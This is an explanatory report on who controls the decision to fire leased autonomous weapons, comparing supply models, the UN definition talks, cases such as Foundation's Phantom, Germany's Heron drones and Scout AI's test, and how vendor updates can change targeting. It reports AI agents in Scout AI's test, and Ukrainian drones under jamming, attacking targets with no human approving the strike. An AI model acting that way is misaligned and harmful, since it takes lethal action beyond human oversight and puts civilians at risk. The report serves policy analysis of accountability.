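# Who decides to fire a leased autonomous weapon: the company that maintains it or the state that uses it

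## What is a leased autonomous weapon, and what counts as the decision to fire it?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. A leased one belongs to the company that builds it, the vendor, which rents it to a client state for its armed forces to use for an agreed period, and usually maintains it. Vendors usually say that a human on the client's side decides to fire. What that claim means depends on which acts count as the decision. Those acts are spread over more time and more people with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle.

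### Four ways to supply a weapon

A lease is one of four common ways for a state to get the use of a weapon it did not build. In a sale with a support contract, the state buys the machine and pays the vendor separately for spare parts, repairs and software updates. In a lease with vendor maintenance, the state pays rent and its own crews operate the machine, while the vendor maintains it and takes it back when the lease ends. In a contractor-operated service, the state pays by the hour or the mission, and company staff run the equipment on the state's instructions. Finally, a state that already owns suitable drones or guns, perhaps from another manufacturer, can license only the software that detects targets or guides the weapon towards them.

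| Supply model | Who owns the machine | Who repairs it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with support contract | Client state | Client state for routine work, vendor for the rest | Client's soldiers |
| Lease with vendor maintenance | Vendor | Vendor | Client's soldiers |
| Contractor-operated service | Usually the vendor | Vendor | Vendor's staff |
| Licensed software | Client state (the vendor keeps the rights in the code) | Client state repairs the hardware, vendor updates the code | Client's soldiers |

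Who owns a weapon is a poor guide to who influences the decision to fire it. A state can own a drone outright and still depend on the vendor for the software that picks out targets. Another state may rent a remotely piloted aircraft and have its own officer choose each target by eye. Real contracts also mix the four models.

### The steps between an order and a shot

Weapons release is the act that frees a weapon to strike a target, or that lets a system start choosing and attacking targets by itself. Release authority is the right, which passes down a chain of command, to order or approve that act. Both terms suggest a single moment, but a strike comes at the end of a series of steps. Seven of them matter here:

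1. Setting the rules of engagement. A government and its commanders lay down when, where and against whom their forces may use force.
2. Choosing target profiles. A target profile is the stored description of what the system treats as a target, such as the signal of a certain radar or the outline of a tank. Someone has to build the profile, load it, and fix how close a match the system needs before it acts.
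3. Activating the system. An operator launches it or switches it on, for a certain area and length of time.
4. Selecting a target. Of all the objects that the sensors pick up, one becomes the object to strike.
5. Approving the attack. Someone with release authority agrees to the strike on that object.
6. Firing. The missile leaves the rail, or the drone dives.
7. Aborting. A person, or the system itself, calls off the attack while there is still time.

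Military staffs divide the work even further. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes NATO's joint targeting cycle. Political guidance first limits the kinds of target that anyone may consider. Analysts then find and study candidates, test the intelligence behind them and confirm that each is a lawful military objective. Staff rank the remaining candidates, and just before the strike the crew must positively identify the object as the one on the list. If selection takes this many steps, it makes little sense to look for one person who took the decision. It is more useful to ask, as Sari does, which tasks humans finish before activation and which they hand to the machine.

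For a leased weapon, part of the decision to fire may be made in the contract. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in an event note on the 2026 meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, identified procurement as the phase at which states specify how humans and machine will interact. A client that leases a system with no approval screen has made a choice about step 5 before it has identified an enemy.

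Soldiers and engineers describe a person's role in an attack as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves the attack. The crew of a remotely piloted drone, for example, watch the video, choose a vehicle and release the missile. With a human on the loop, the system selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles work this way in their automatic mode, because the crew may have only seconds to react. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack after activation. A standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles an area until it detects a hostile radar and then dives on it.

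"In the loop" means that a human approves (step 5). "On the loop" means that no human approves, but one can still abort (step 7). "Out of the loop" means that no human does anything after activation (step 3).

None of the labels covers steps 1 and 2. A vendor that advertises a human in the loop promises human approval but doesn't say who wrote the target profile that put the vehicle on the operator's screen. The labels also describe a setting more than a machine, since many air-defence systems can run in either an approval mode or an automatic mode, and the crew picks one.

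### The definition from the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so agreeing on wording is hard. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) does the drafting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from December, provisionally defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technical parts that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to perform any of those tasks. Engaging a target means attacking it.

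Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator makes the targeting decisions, and some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The experts adopted their final report, which contains a definition, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to states the following week, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Hours before the adoption, he had said on the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose for which its makers designed it, according to the automatic United Nations transcript of that day. A weapon that can attack by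 itself would therefore seem to remain an autonomous weapon even when the client's soldiers approve every shot.

In den Bosch also explained that a weapon is autonomous if people choose only a category of target, such as hostile radars, and the system determines which radar to hit. The definition excludes a weapon if the people planning the attack have themselves selected a particular formation as the target.

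That distinction can be hard to draw. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes ATACMS, a missile that the US Army designed to carry anti-armour submunitions to a group of vehicles that a human had chosen. Each submunition then searched for a vehicle and attacked it on its own. On the chair's reading, the weapon probably falls outside the definition because a person chose the group. The Harpy falls inside it because its operators need only give it a class of radar and an area to search.

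American policy puts the boundary in much the same place. The United States told the expert group that its military counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons with a human "on the loop", meaning an operator who supervises them. Weapons that engage only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected count as semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists some "fire and forget" missiles as examples, because they steer themselves to a target that a person has already identified.

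Sari would drop "identify" from the UN wording, as the experts did in May 2025 before putting it back that December. He would let "select" cover both functions, because humans always do part of the identifying when they build the profile and set the threshold for a match. This would also address the worry that a token human contribution to one function could take a weapon out of the definition. That worry applies with some force to vendors, who have a commercial interest in showing that a person was involved somewhere.

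Other observers were content with the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the July draft of it workable and urged states not to narrow it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) includes the definition among the positive elements of the final report, though it otherwise finds the report badly watered down. The definition is not yet binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition is descriptive and open to later change. In November 2026 states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

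### Activation as the decisive act

A crew that flies a drone by remote control still has to approve and fire after launch. With an autonomous weapon, activation can be the last human action before a strike. Suppose an officer of the client state launches a radar-hunting drone at six in the morning to search a stretch of coast for eight hours. At eleven it detects a signal that matches its library, and dives. Nobody on the client's side acts at that point. The officer's decision at six covered every radar that might switch on along that coast before two in the afternoon. This is why the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit, or when and where.

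People did much of the thinking behind the strike even earlier. According to Sari's Lieber Institute post, the Harpy's "human designers and operators" classed active hostile radars as lawful targets, assembled the library of signals, and set the confidence required for a match. The weapon gathers the data, assesses the match and selects the emitter it attacks. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb, does a larger share of the work itself. In its automatic recognition mode, it learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike, then compares what its camera sees with what it has learned.

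The word "designers" matters for a lease because designers work for the vendor. Where they built the library, they did part of the human work that justifies the strike.

Lawyers disagree about what the officer must judge when activating the weapon. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. According to Sari, the Red Cross committee holds that only humans may make legal judgements, and concludes that the attack begins at activation. On this view, the officer must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the system might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period. The committee wants tight limits on target types, area and duration because an officer could hardly make that judgement without them.

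Sari answers that no one can finish verifying a target before it has been found. He breaks verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that this particular object is the one to strike. An officer may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari (2026), the working paper behind the post, concludes that the duty to verify is not complete until the system has selected a specific object. Sari adds that if machines may never perform any part of a legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, though the committee itself does not draw that conclusion.

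Sari's argument is stronger on what verification involves, but the committee's is stronger on a practical point: activation may be the officer's last chance to prevent a bad strike, whatever duties remain afterwards. Sari sees three ways to meet those duties after launch. The system can hand control back to a person before it attacks, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever an attack would call for a judgement beyond its abilities. All three have drawbacks. Handing back control slows the attack, current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and a weapon that keeps breaking off is less useful. All three also depend on the weapon's design, which is usually the vendor's work when the weapon is leased.

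### Three parties and seven steps

Besides the vendor and the client, the third party is the home state, where the vendor has its headquarters. The home state licenses the vendor's exports, often with conditions on what the client, called the "end user" in export papers, may do with the weapon. The home state's rules for its own forces do not automatically apply to the client. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies to the Department of Defense and its components (see the annotated text in CNAS 2023), so a foreign client that leases an American system has to write its own policy on who approves a strike.

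For any lease, the question is which of the seven steps the client state controls, which the vendor can shape or prevent, and where the home state can intervene. The officer who launched the drone at six controlled step 3. If the vendor supplied the signal library, the officer may have had little say in step 2, and if the vendor built no way to recall the drone, no human could have performed step 7 at eleven.

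## Who does what in the arrangements that exist today?

Companies and defence ministries rarely publish a weapons contract in full. When they describe one, they usually disclose who owns the machine and who repairs it. They disclose much less about who changes its software, and least about who approves an attack. An outsider can trace some of the seven steps in any given case, but never all.

### Foundation's Phantom robot

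Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, makes a man-sized humanoid robot called Phantom. It first pitched the robot for factories and warehouses, then turned to defence in 2025. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder and former US Marine, told TIME magazine that he wants Phantom to wield "any kind of weapon that a human can". The report also appears in The Independent (Uganda) as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026).

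Foundation leases its robots rather than selling them, according to Assembly Magazine. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said "We lease them today for $100,000 per robot per year" in an interview carried by Hindustan Times, *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. Sacra, an investment-research site, says Foundation supplies whole fleets under service contracts to both defence customers and manufacturers.

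Armies may get different terms. In July 2026 Pathak told Reuters that government customers buy the logistics and reconnaissance robots for about $300,000 each, and that the lease applies to the commercial version. 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*, a Ukrainian news report, repeats those figures and adds that Euronews gave a lower price for military buyers, close to the commercial one. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* gives a unit cost of about $150,000. On the Reuters figures, a buyer pays the equivalent of three years' rent and owns the robot. Foundation would then no longer own an armed Phantom, so its hold over the machine would come from its software and spare parts.

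Foundation says a human will authorise any shot, but it has worded the promise in several ways. TIME reported that the company "insists" human approval is its intention for Phantom. The Next Web reported that operators keep final authority over lethal decisions. NextGen Defense reported more loosely that Foundation would not give the robot full autonomy in combat decisions, which leaves room for partial autonomy. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, reported that Pathak can envision a future of autonomous weapons.

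All but the loosest of these versions cover approving the attack (step 5), but they don't specify who does the earlier steps. According to 24 Канал, the software may handle movement, navigation and object recognition, while a person confirms the use of a weapon. Recognising objects is a large part of selecting a target (step 4), and it relies on a target profile that somebody has to write (step 2). Foundation's engineers train the robot's software, so they would probably write the profile too unless the client insisted on doing it. The promise also doesn't specify who would employ the operator, so either a soldier or a Foundation technician at the controls would satisfy it.

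Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. TIME therefore overstated the policy when it said that Pentagon protocols allow automated systems to engage only with human approval. Foundation's promise goes further than the American rules, and the company could loosen that promise without breaking those rules.

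A humanoid also makes human approval harder to build into the hardware. LeBlanc wants Phantom to use the guns and grenade launchers that the US military already owns. An armed drone fires on an electronic release command, and engineers can require human approval before that command is sent. An ordinary shotgun has no electronic release, so if the robot's software can pull the trigger, only more software prevents an unapproved shot, and Foundation writes that software too. A client could fit a lock to the weapon, but would lose some of the convenience that LeBlanc advertises.

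Pathak's accounts of weapons testing are hard to reconcile. Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* reports him saying that the American pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them, and that weaponisation is part of the testing in Ukraine. But DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem* reports that in July he told Euronews weapons tests could begin the following year, after the Ukrainian pilots. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) led with the 2027 date.

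### What outsiders could confirm about Phantom

The Ukrainian trials may not have taken place. Foundation said in February 2026 that it had sent two robots to Ukraine to test supply runs and reconnaissance. Later reports repeated this, and CNBC added that the tests had US government support and involved Ukrainian officials. It also reported that Pathak said the robot had shown it could deliver and collect loads. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment and the Pentagon did not comment, according to Головне в Україні's *В Україні випробовують гуманоїдів для війни проти Росії*, which relayed the CNBC story.

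In November 2026 Focal News, a local news site in San Francisco, checked the claim with people outside the company for its article *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with Foundation's team, said they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc wrote in an email that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo".

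The site published the story under a staff byline, so it deserves some caution. Brave1's denial also covers demonstrations, and a Ukrainian unit could in principle have tested the robots without telling Brave1. Still, the story names two sources outside the company, while the earlier reports seem to rest largely on what Pathak and LeBlanc told journalists. For now, the Ukrainian deployment is a company claim that a witness disputes, so it isn't evidence of how Phantom's human approval works in the field.

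Foundation has contracts with the US military, but their total value is uncertain. In April 2026, the Fox Business article *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* reported that the company had recently secured a $24 million contract. TIME had already given the same figure in March as the combined value of several research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force, so the April article seems to have presented an existing total as a new award.

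Focal News found no such contract under Foundation's name in federal spending records. It found four contracts, worth $3.22 million in total, held by Foundation's subsidiary Boardwalk Robotics. Abdullahi (2026), in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration*, cites at least $18 million, from NBC Bay Area's review of federal contracting data. Part of the gap may arise because one count used the contracts' maximum value and the other used money already committed, or because one included work held by a partner. On either count, the money Foundation has described is for research, and no public account names an army that leases an armed Phantom.

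The robot is some way from being ready for combat. A Phantom failed to load mortar shells within 15 minutes during a visit in July, according to Focal News, and TIME's reporters saw one fall over more than once. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology is a decade or more behind what the market expects. Pathak told the Hindustan Times that Foundation had deployed around 10 robots, while the company's plan for 2026, according to Assembly Magazine, had been 10,000.

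Anyone who leases a Phantom would depend on Foundation to keep it working. Around 20 motors move the robot, and a minor glitch can disable any of them, according to TIME. *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that the company failed to pay its staff on 30 October 2026. LeBlanc, whom Foundation has since dismissed, is suing the company and alleges that it owes vendors and creditors about $7 million (Focal News, *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages*, 2026). Foundation accuses him of misconduct, and no court has ruled on the dispute yet. If the company failed, a client that owned its robots would face the same shortage of parts and updates as one that leased them, but under a lease creditors might also pursue the robots themselves.

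### Germany's Heron drones

Germany's lease of the Heron TP, a large reconnaissance drone from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a much more conventional arrangement. Janes reports that the German procurement office signed an operator agreement with Airbus in June 2018 to bridge the gap between the older Heron 1 and a future European drone. Airbus (2018) said the armed forces would get five aircraft that can carry weapons, four sets of ground equipment, training facilities and all the services needed to operate the system.

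The vendor is two companies. IAI builds the aircraft, and Airbus DS Airborne Solutions, an Airbus subsidiary, adapts them to German requirements and supports them. Jennings's *Heron TP makes maiden German flight* describes the aircraft as leased and Airbus as the lead contractor. Under an ordinary lease, Germany would not own them, but the public descriptions leave open whether Airbus or IAI does. Israel is also involved, as IAI's home state.

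Airbus runs the contract on what it calls an industrial operator model. Airbus (2025) lists its services as training German military personnel, basic operation, maintenance, repair and the supply of flight hours, and does not list weapons release among them.

The company has been less consistent about who operates the drone. In April 2025 Airbus (2025) said that its subsidiary "operated, maintained and evaluated" the Heron TP for the air force. Airbus' *Partnering for mission-ready performance* describes the German Air Force as the operator and Airbus as the provider of "full operational, maintenance and data-management services".

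The most likely way to reconcile the two is that "operate" covers different jobs. Company staff could prepare the aircraft, run the ground equipment and keep the system ready to fly, while military crews fly the missions and decide what to look at. The phrase "basic operation" in the data sheet fits that reading. But Airbus has not said publicly how the jobs are divided, and the division matters a good deal. If a company pilot handled take-off and landing and then passed control to a soldier, the soldier would still fly the part of the mission in which an attack could happen.

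The older Heron 1 offers a clearer precedent. The German Air Force flew it over Afghanistan from March 2010 and over Mali from November 2016, under what Airbus (2020) called a joint operator model. According to Airbus DS Airborne Solutions, Airbus supplied, maintained and repaired the drones, while the air force operated them. By 2020 the two deployments had passed 57,500 flight hours, more than 11,500 of them in Mali, where flights averaged between nine and ten hours. These were surveillance flights, so they show that the division of labour works for flying a military drone over a war zone but give little evidence of how it would work for attacks.

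Germany has also left some of its leased aircraft in the manufacturer's country. The first Heron TP travelled from Ben Gurion airport to Jagel, in northern Germany, in April 2024. In January 2026 two of the five aircraft were at Jagel and three were still at Tel Nof, an Israeli base, according to *SeaGuardian* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The defence ministry expected to bring those three, and three more it had ordered, to Jagel by mid-2026. Until an aircraft reaches Germany, the air force needs Israel's cooperation to modify or fly it.

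German military authorities do decide whether the Heron TP's design is airworthy. Jennings reports that the German Military Aviation Authority awarded the aircraft its type certificate in late 2022. That certification covers whether the drone can fly safely over a town, but not whether its sensors can tell a lorry from a missile launcher.

A Heron TP used in an attack would be a remotely operated weapon with a human in the loop, so its lease shows more about how leases divide work in general than about how a lease of an autonomous weapon would divide it.

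### Paying for flight hours and crews

Some states buy flight hours instead of the drone. Britain paid by the hour for Hermes 450 surveillance flights over Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Heron TP contract also includes flight hours. Such a contract leaves some practical decisions to the vendor. A commander who wants more hours than the contract covers has to ask the company. The company also decides how many aircraft and mechanics it needs to deliver the contracted hours.

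The German navy is buying eight unarmed MQ-9B SeaGuardian drones from the American company General Atomics to patrol the sea and hunt submarines. Deliveries start in 2028. According to netzpolitik.org, the navy will control the drones from its base at Nordholz. The order also includes two years of initial operation, with spare parts and "the personnel necessary for operation", and an option to extend this by three years.

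That phrase could mean mechanics, sensor operators or pilots. If it means pilots, the navy would own aircraft that a company's employees fly, which reverses the usual lease arrangement. Either way, a state that has bought its drones may rely on the vendor's staff more than a state that leases its drones.

Surveillance contractors do not fire weapons, but they can contribute to the decision to fire. Airbus says it "evaluated" the Heron TP, which may refer to the images as well as the aircraft, and it lists data management among its services. Someone who studies drone footage and reports that a building is a weapons store has helped to select a target (step 4), even if an officer approves the strike an hour later. Airbus says that on the Baltic flights the drone sends what it collects to NATO agencies in real time.

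Ukraine lets companies form their own air-defence teams, which work under Air Force command. A company's employees can operate the gun or interceptor, while the state keeps the authority to order its use. The person who fires is therefore not necessarily a soldier of the client state, though whether employees may lawfully fire is a separate question.

### An autonomous attack in a vendor's test

The clearest public example of a system attacking by itself is a test by Scout AI, a software company based south of San Francisco. The company wants to add its software to vehicles, tanks and drones that the American military already has. A client would license only the software. In February 2026, TIME reported, the company gave its Fury AI Orchestrator the last known location of an enemy vehicle. Seven AI agents (programs that act on their own initiative) then sent out ground and air vehicles, found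 the target and destroyed it without further human intervention.

In that test, a person chose the vehicle and gave its colour and location in the initial order, which narrowed the agents' search. Under the UN expert group chair's distinction, the people who chose the vehicle might argue that they had selected the target themselves. But the agents still had to decide which object their sensors detected was the blue vehicle, and no one checked their decision before the attack. Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, told TIME that agents can replace the whole kill chain, meaning every stage from finding an enemy to destroying it.

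Scout AI was negotiating Pentagon contracts worth $225 million when TIME wrote about it. In its demonstration, Scout AI built the system and ran the attack itself, so the test leaves open three questions that a military customer would have to settle: who writes the orders, who may change the agents' instructions after delivery, and whether a person can interrupt an attack between the order and the explosion.

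Some of the Ukrainian forces' small drones attack Russian soldiers with no human in the loop when jamming cuts the radio link, according to TIME. This example does not involve leasing, but it shows that a remotely operated weapon can become autonomous mid-mission. Similarly, a Phantom whose radio did not work inside a building would have to either wait for a person's approval or fire without it, and its software would determine which.

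The word "autonomous" in a product description may refer only to how a vehicle travels. TIME calls Anduril's Ghost Shark, a submarine that the Australian navy already uses, autonomous but does not report that it selects or attacks targets by itself. Likewise, Phantom can walk without a remote pilot, but that does not establish whether it could choose whom to shoot.

### The cases compared

Of the systems in the table, only Scout AI's has publicly carried out an attack without a person approving the target, and that was in a company test. The three German drones are remotely piloted. Phantom has some autonomy in how it moves, but its maker has promised that a person will make any decision to attack.

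| System | Who owns it | Who maintains it | Who moves or flies it | Who updates the software | Who approves or fires | Attacks by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's Phantom | Vendor if leased, client if bought | Probably the vendor under a lease; terms not public | Its own software, with a human operator | Foundation; client's right to refuse an update not public | A human operator, according to Foundation; whose employee not public | Not demonstrated |
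| Heron 1 (Germany, from 2010) | Vendor side | Airbus | German Air Force | Not public | Surveillance only | No |
| Heron TP (Germany) | Vendor side; which company not public | Airbus | Air force crews, with Airbus providing "basic operation" | Not public | Probably air force crews; rules not public | No, remotely piloted |
| SeaGuardian (Germany, from 2028) | German navy | Vendor supplies parts for at least two years | Navy base controls it; role of the vendor's staff not public | Not public | Unarmed on delivery | No |
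| Scout AI's Fury (test, 2026) | Client would own the vehicles and weapons | Not public | AI agents | Probably Scout AI | A person gives the first order, and the agents do the rest | Yes, in the company's test |

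## How can the vendor's maintenance change what the weapon fires at?

For several of the systems in that table, no public source shows who updates the software. This would matter less for an older weapon, because maintenance mostly restores it to the condition in which the client accepted it. But when a weapon uses software to find its targets, an engineer who recalibrates or updates it can also change which objects it treats as targets. In terms of the seven steps, the vendor then alters the target profile (step 2) or the selection of a target (step 4), while the client's officer approves attacks (step 5) as before.

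### From training images to an alert

Most software that recognises objects learns from examples. Engineers gather images, radar returns or radio signals, label each one ("tank", "lorry", "ambulance"), and adjust a mathematical model until its answers match the labels. The model learns what a tank looks like from these examples, not from a written description, so whoever chooses the examples largely chooses the target profile. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019), trained systems reflect their data, including unintended biases, and this becomes more dangerous when such a system is connected to a weapon. If nearly all the pictures of rocket launchers come from summer exercises, the model may learn to rely partly on green fields and do badly in snow.

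The Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile from the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, has been described as trained on more than 800,000 frames and able to lock onto fixed targets in an emergency without an operator's help. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), who quote this description in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that the frames amount to a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside. The number of frames is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a few thousand varied pictures can teach a model more than hours of similar ones. A client would learn more from a list of which vehicles the frames show, in what weather, from what height, and how many are civilian.

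If the vendor retrained the model on new examples, a new class of target would probably appear in a menu, but a change in what the model counts as part of an existing class would not be displayed anywhere. To find that change, the client would have to keep its own test images, which the vendor has never had, and run the old and new versions on them.

The model usually outputs a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "rocket launcher" when it assesses a parked vehicle. The confidence threshold is the score at which the software alerts an operator or, in an autonomous weapon, starts an attack. Lowering the threshold makes the system detect more enemy launchers but also mistake more farm machinery for launchers. The threshold can be a single number in a settings file, which a technician can change in seconds. If the technician lowered it, the client would see more alerts and might well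 attribute them to increased enemy activity.

A client that sets the alert threshold itself has less control than it appears to, because a score can mean different things in different versions of a model. If a retrained model gives 0.83 to vehicles that the old one scored at 0.70, a client that has kept its threshold at 0.80 will start receiving alerts about vehicles that the software used to ignore.

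### A constructed example

This example and its figures are invented. A client state leases drones that watch a road and the villages beside it. The drones fly over 1,000 objects, mostly vehicles, and 20 of the objects are military. The software flags some of the objects, and an operator reviews each alert and may approve a strike. The vendor then delivers an update.

| | Before the update | After the update |
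|---|---|---|
| Military objects flagged | 80% | 95% |
| Civilian objects flagged | 0.5% | 2% |
| Genuine alerts (from 20 military objects) | 16 | 19 |
| False alerts (from 980 civilian objects) | about 5 | about 20 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 77% | 49% |

The last row is the share of alerts that are genuine, which is 16 ÷ (16 + 4.9) before the update and 19 ÷ (19 + 19.6) after it. The operator is the same person with the same authority to fire, but an alert probably pointed to a military object before the update and is now about as likely to point to a civilian one. The update adds about 18 alerts, and only three of them concern a military object.

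This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The vendor can truthfully report that the software now finds 95% of targets instead of 80%. If the client asks about errors, the vendor can add that the software still classifies 98% of all objects correctly, against 99% before. Neither figure shows that the alerts have become less reliable. Because civilian objects outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, even a low false-alert rate produces many false alerts. To find 95% of the military objects and keep the alerts as reliable as before, the vendor would have had to hold that rate to about 0.6%.

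Testing can miss the change too. If the vendor tries both versions on 500 military and 500 civilian objects, 99% of the old version's alerts are genuine and 98% of the new version's. Those figures are accurate, but they are a poor guide to a road where only 20 objects in 1,000 are military. If the client's staff run a small test by driving 50 civilian vehicles past the drone, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the new version will flag none of them.

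During operations, the client would see alerts rise from about 21 to about 39 for every 1,000 objects. It could attribute the rise to the software only if it had recorded how many earlier alerts proved right. Whether the operators would catch the extra false alerts depends on how people respond to a machine's suggestions.

If the same software ran on a weapon that attacks without approval, the false alerts would become attacks. The update would add three hits on military objects and about 15 attacks on civilian ones. Many systems would check an object several times before attacking, which would lower both numbers but not necessarily improve the ratio.

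### Calibration, updates, diagnostics and default modes

Sensors drift with age and rough handling, so maintenance includes calibrating them. The recognition model relies entirely on the sensor's output. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) gives sensitivity to small input changes as one reason traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A mechanic who fits a slightly sharper camera may therefore push some objects over the model's threshold for identifying a target without touching the software. The client's service record would show that someone calibrated the sensor, but not that the work affected targeting. Flying the drone past the same parked vehicles before and after the service would reveal a large change in what the model recognizes, though perhaps not a small one.

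A single software update can carry a new model, a new threshold and new code for handling sensor data. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) that lawyers reviewing earlier weapons dealt with relatively static software, whose behaviour stayed fixed once the weapon was in service. Vendors can now send updates by data link, without a mechanic's visit, and the pace of these updates makes it harder to keep auditable records current.

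Mako also describes how separate the software has become from the aircraft. In April 2026, Northrop Grumman's test aircraft Talon IQ switched between autonomy programs from Applied Intuition, Accelint and Northrop Grumman itself during a three-hour flight. His account covers manoeuvres and mentions no weapons. If engineers could also switch targeting software in flight, a crew could take off with one set of target profiles and attack with another.

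Mako presents this as an advantage. The US Air Force owns the common interface that lets different companies' software run on different aircraft, so it doesn't have to depend on one vendor, and reviewers can examine logs from the test flights. Those benefits go to whoever owns the interface. A state that leases a closed system from a single company has no rival software to compare it with, and gets the logs only if the vendor agrees to share them.

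Updates are likely to become more frequent. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires American forces to deliver software changes continuously through automated pipelines with built-in testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Pentagon contracts must give the government enough rights in the code to maintain and modify it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, when teams use AI tools to write code, the instruction also requires them to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. A foreign client has no automatic right to those records.

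A client would normally know that an update had arrived, at least if the vendor has to ask before installing it, but it would be harder for the client to know what the update did. In the constructed example, "Improved detection of vehicles" would be a fair description of the update, but it doesn't mention false alerts.

Remote diagnostics send the vendor reports of the weapon's faults and performance, sometimes with recordings from its sensors. Engineers can use those recordings to train the next version, so footage from the client's drones may change the target profile. The vendor also decides what counts as a fault. If its engineers log every missed launcher as a failure but never hear about the false alerts that operators dismissed, they will tend to build a next version that flags more objects. A client that monitors its networks would notice data leaving the weapon, but it could not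 see how the vendor used it.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* recommends that military models keep a record linking each input to the action or recommendation that followed, because people will mostly be able to analyse lethal encounters only afterwards. With such a record, a client could compare alerts before and after an update. If the record is stored on the vendor's servers, the client has to ask the vendor why the weapon's behaviour changed.

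Default modes are the settings that a system starts with, or returns to when a technician resets it or replaces a computer. They can determine which classes of target are active, how long a drone searches, and whether a gun waits for approval. A gun that its crew always kept in approval mode could come back from the workshop in automatic mode. Of all these changes, a client could spot this one most easily, provided that the screen shows the mode. A list of active target classes several menus down is easier to overlook. The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires interfaces that clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

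Customers may also start asking for more permissive defaults. The American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and describes current practice as a human initiating the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the change may not come soon. If it does, vendors that build for the American military will have reason to make automatic operation the default, and their other clients may receive the same product.

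### What the weapon may do without fresh human input

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, uses the term "permission state" for the set of actions that a weapon's software may execute without fresh human input. In a narrow permission state, a drone might navigate, follow a vehicle and propose it as a target, while in a wider one it might also attack. Commanders and operators keep legal authority in both cases, but engineers write the rules that widen or narrow the permission state, and on a leased weapon those engineers usually work for the vendor.

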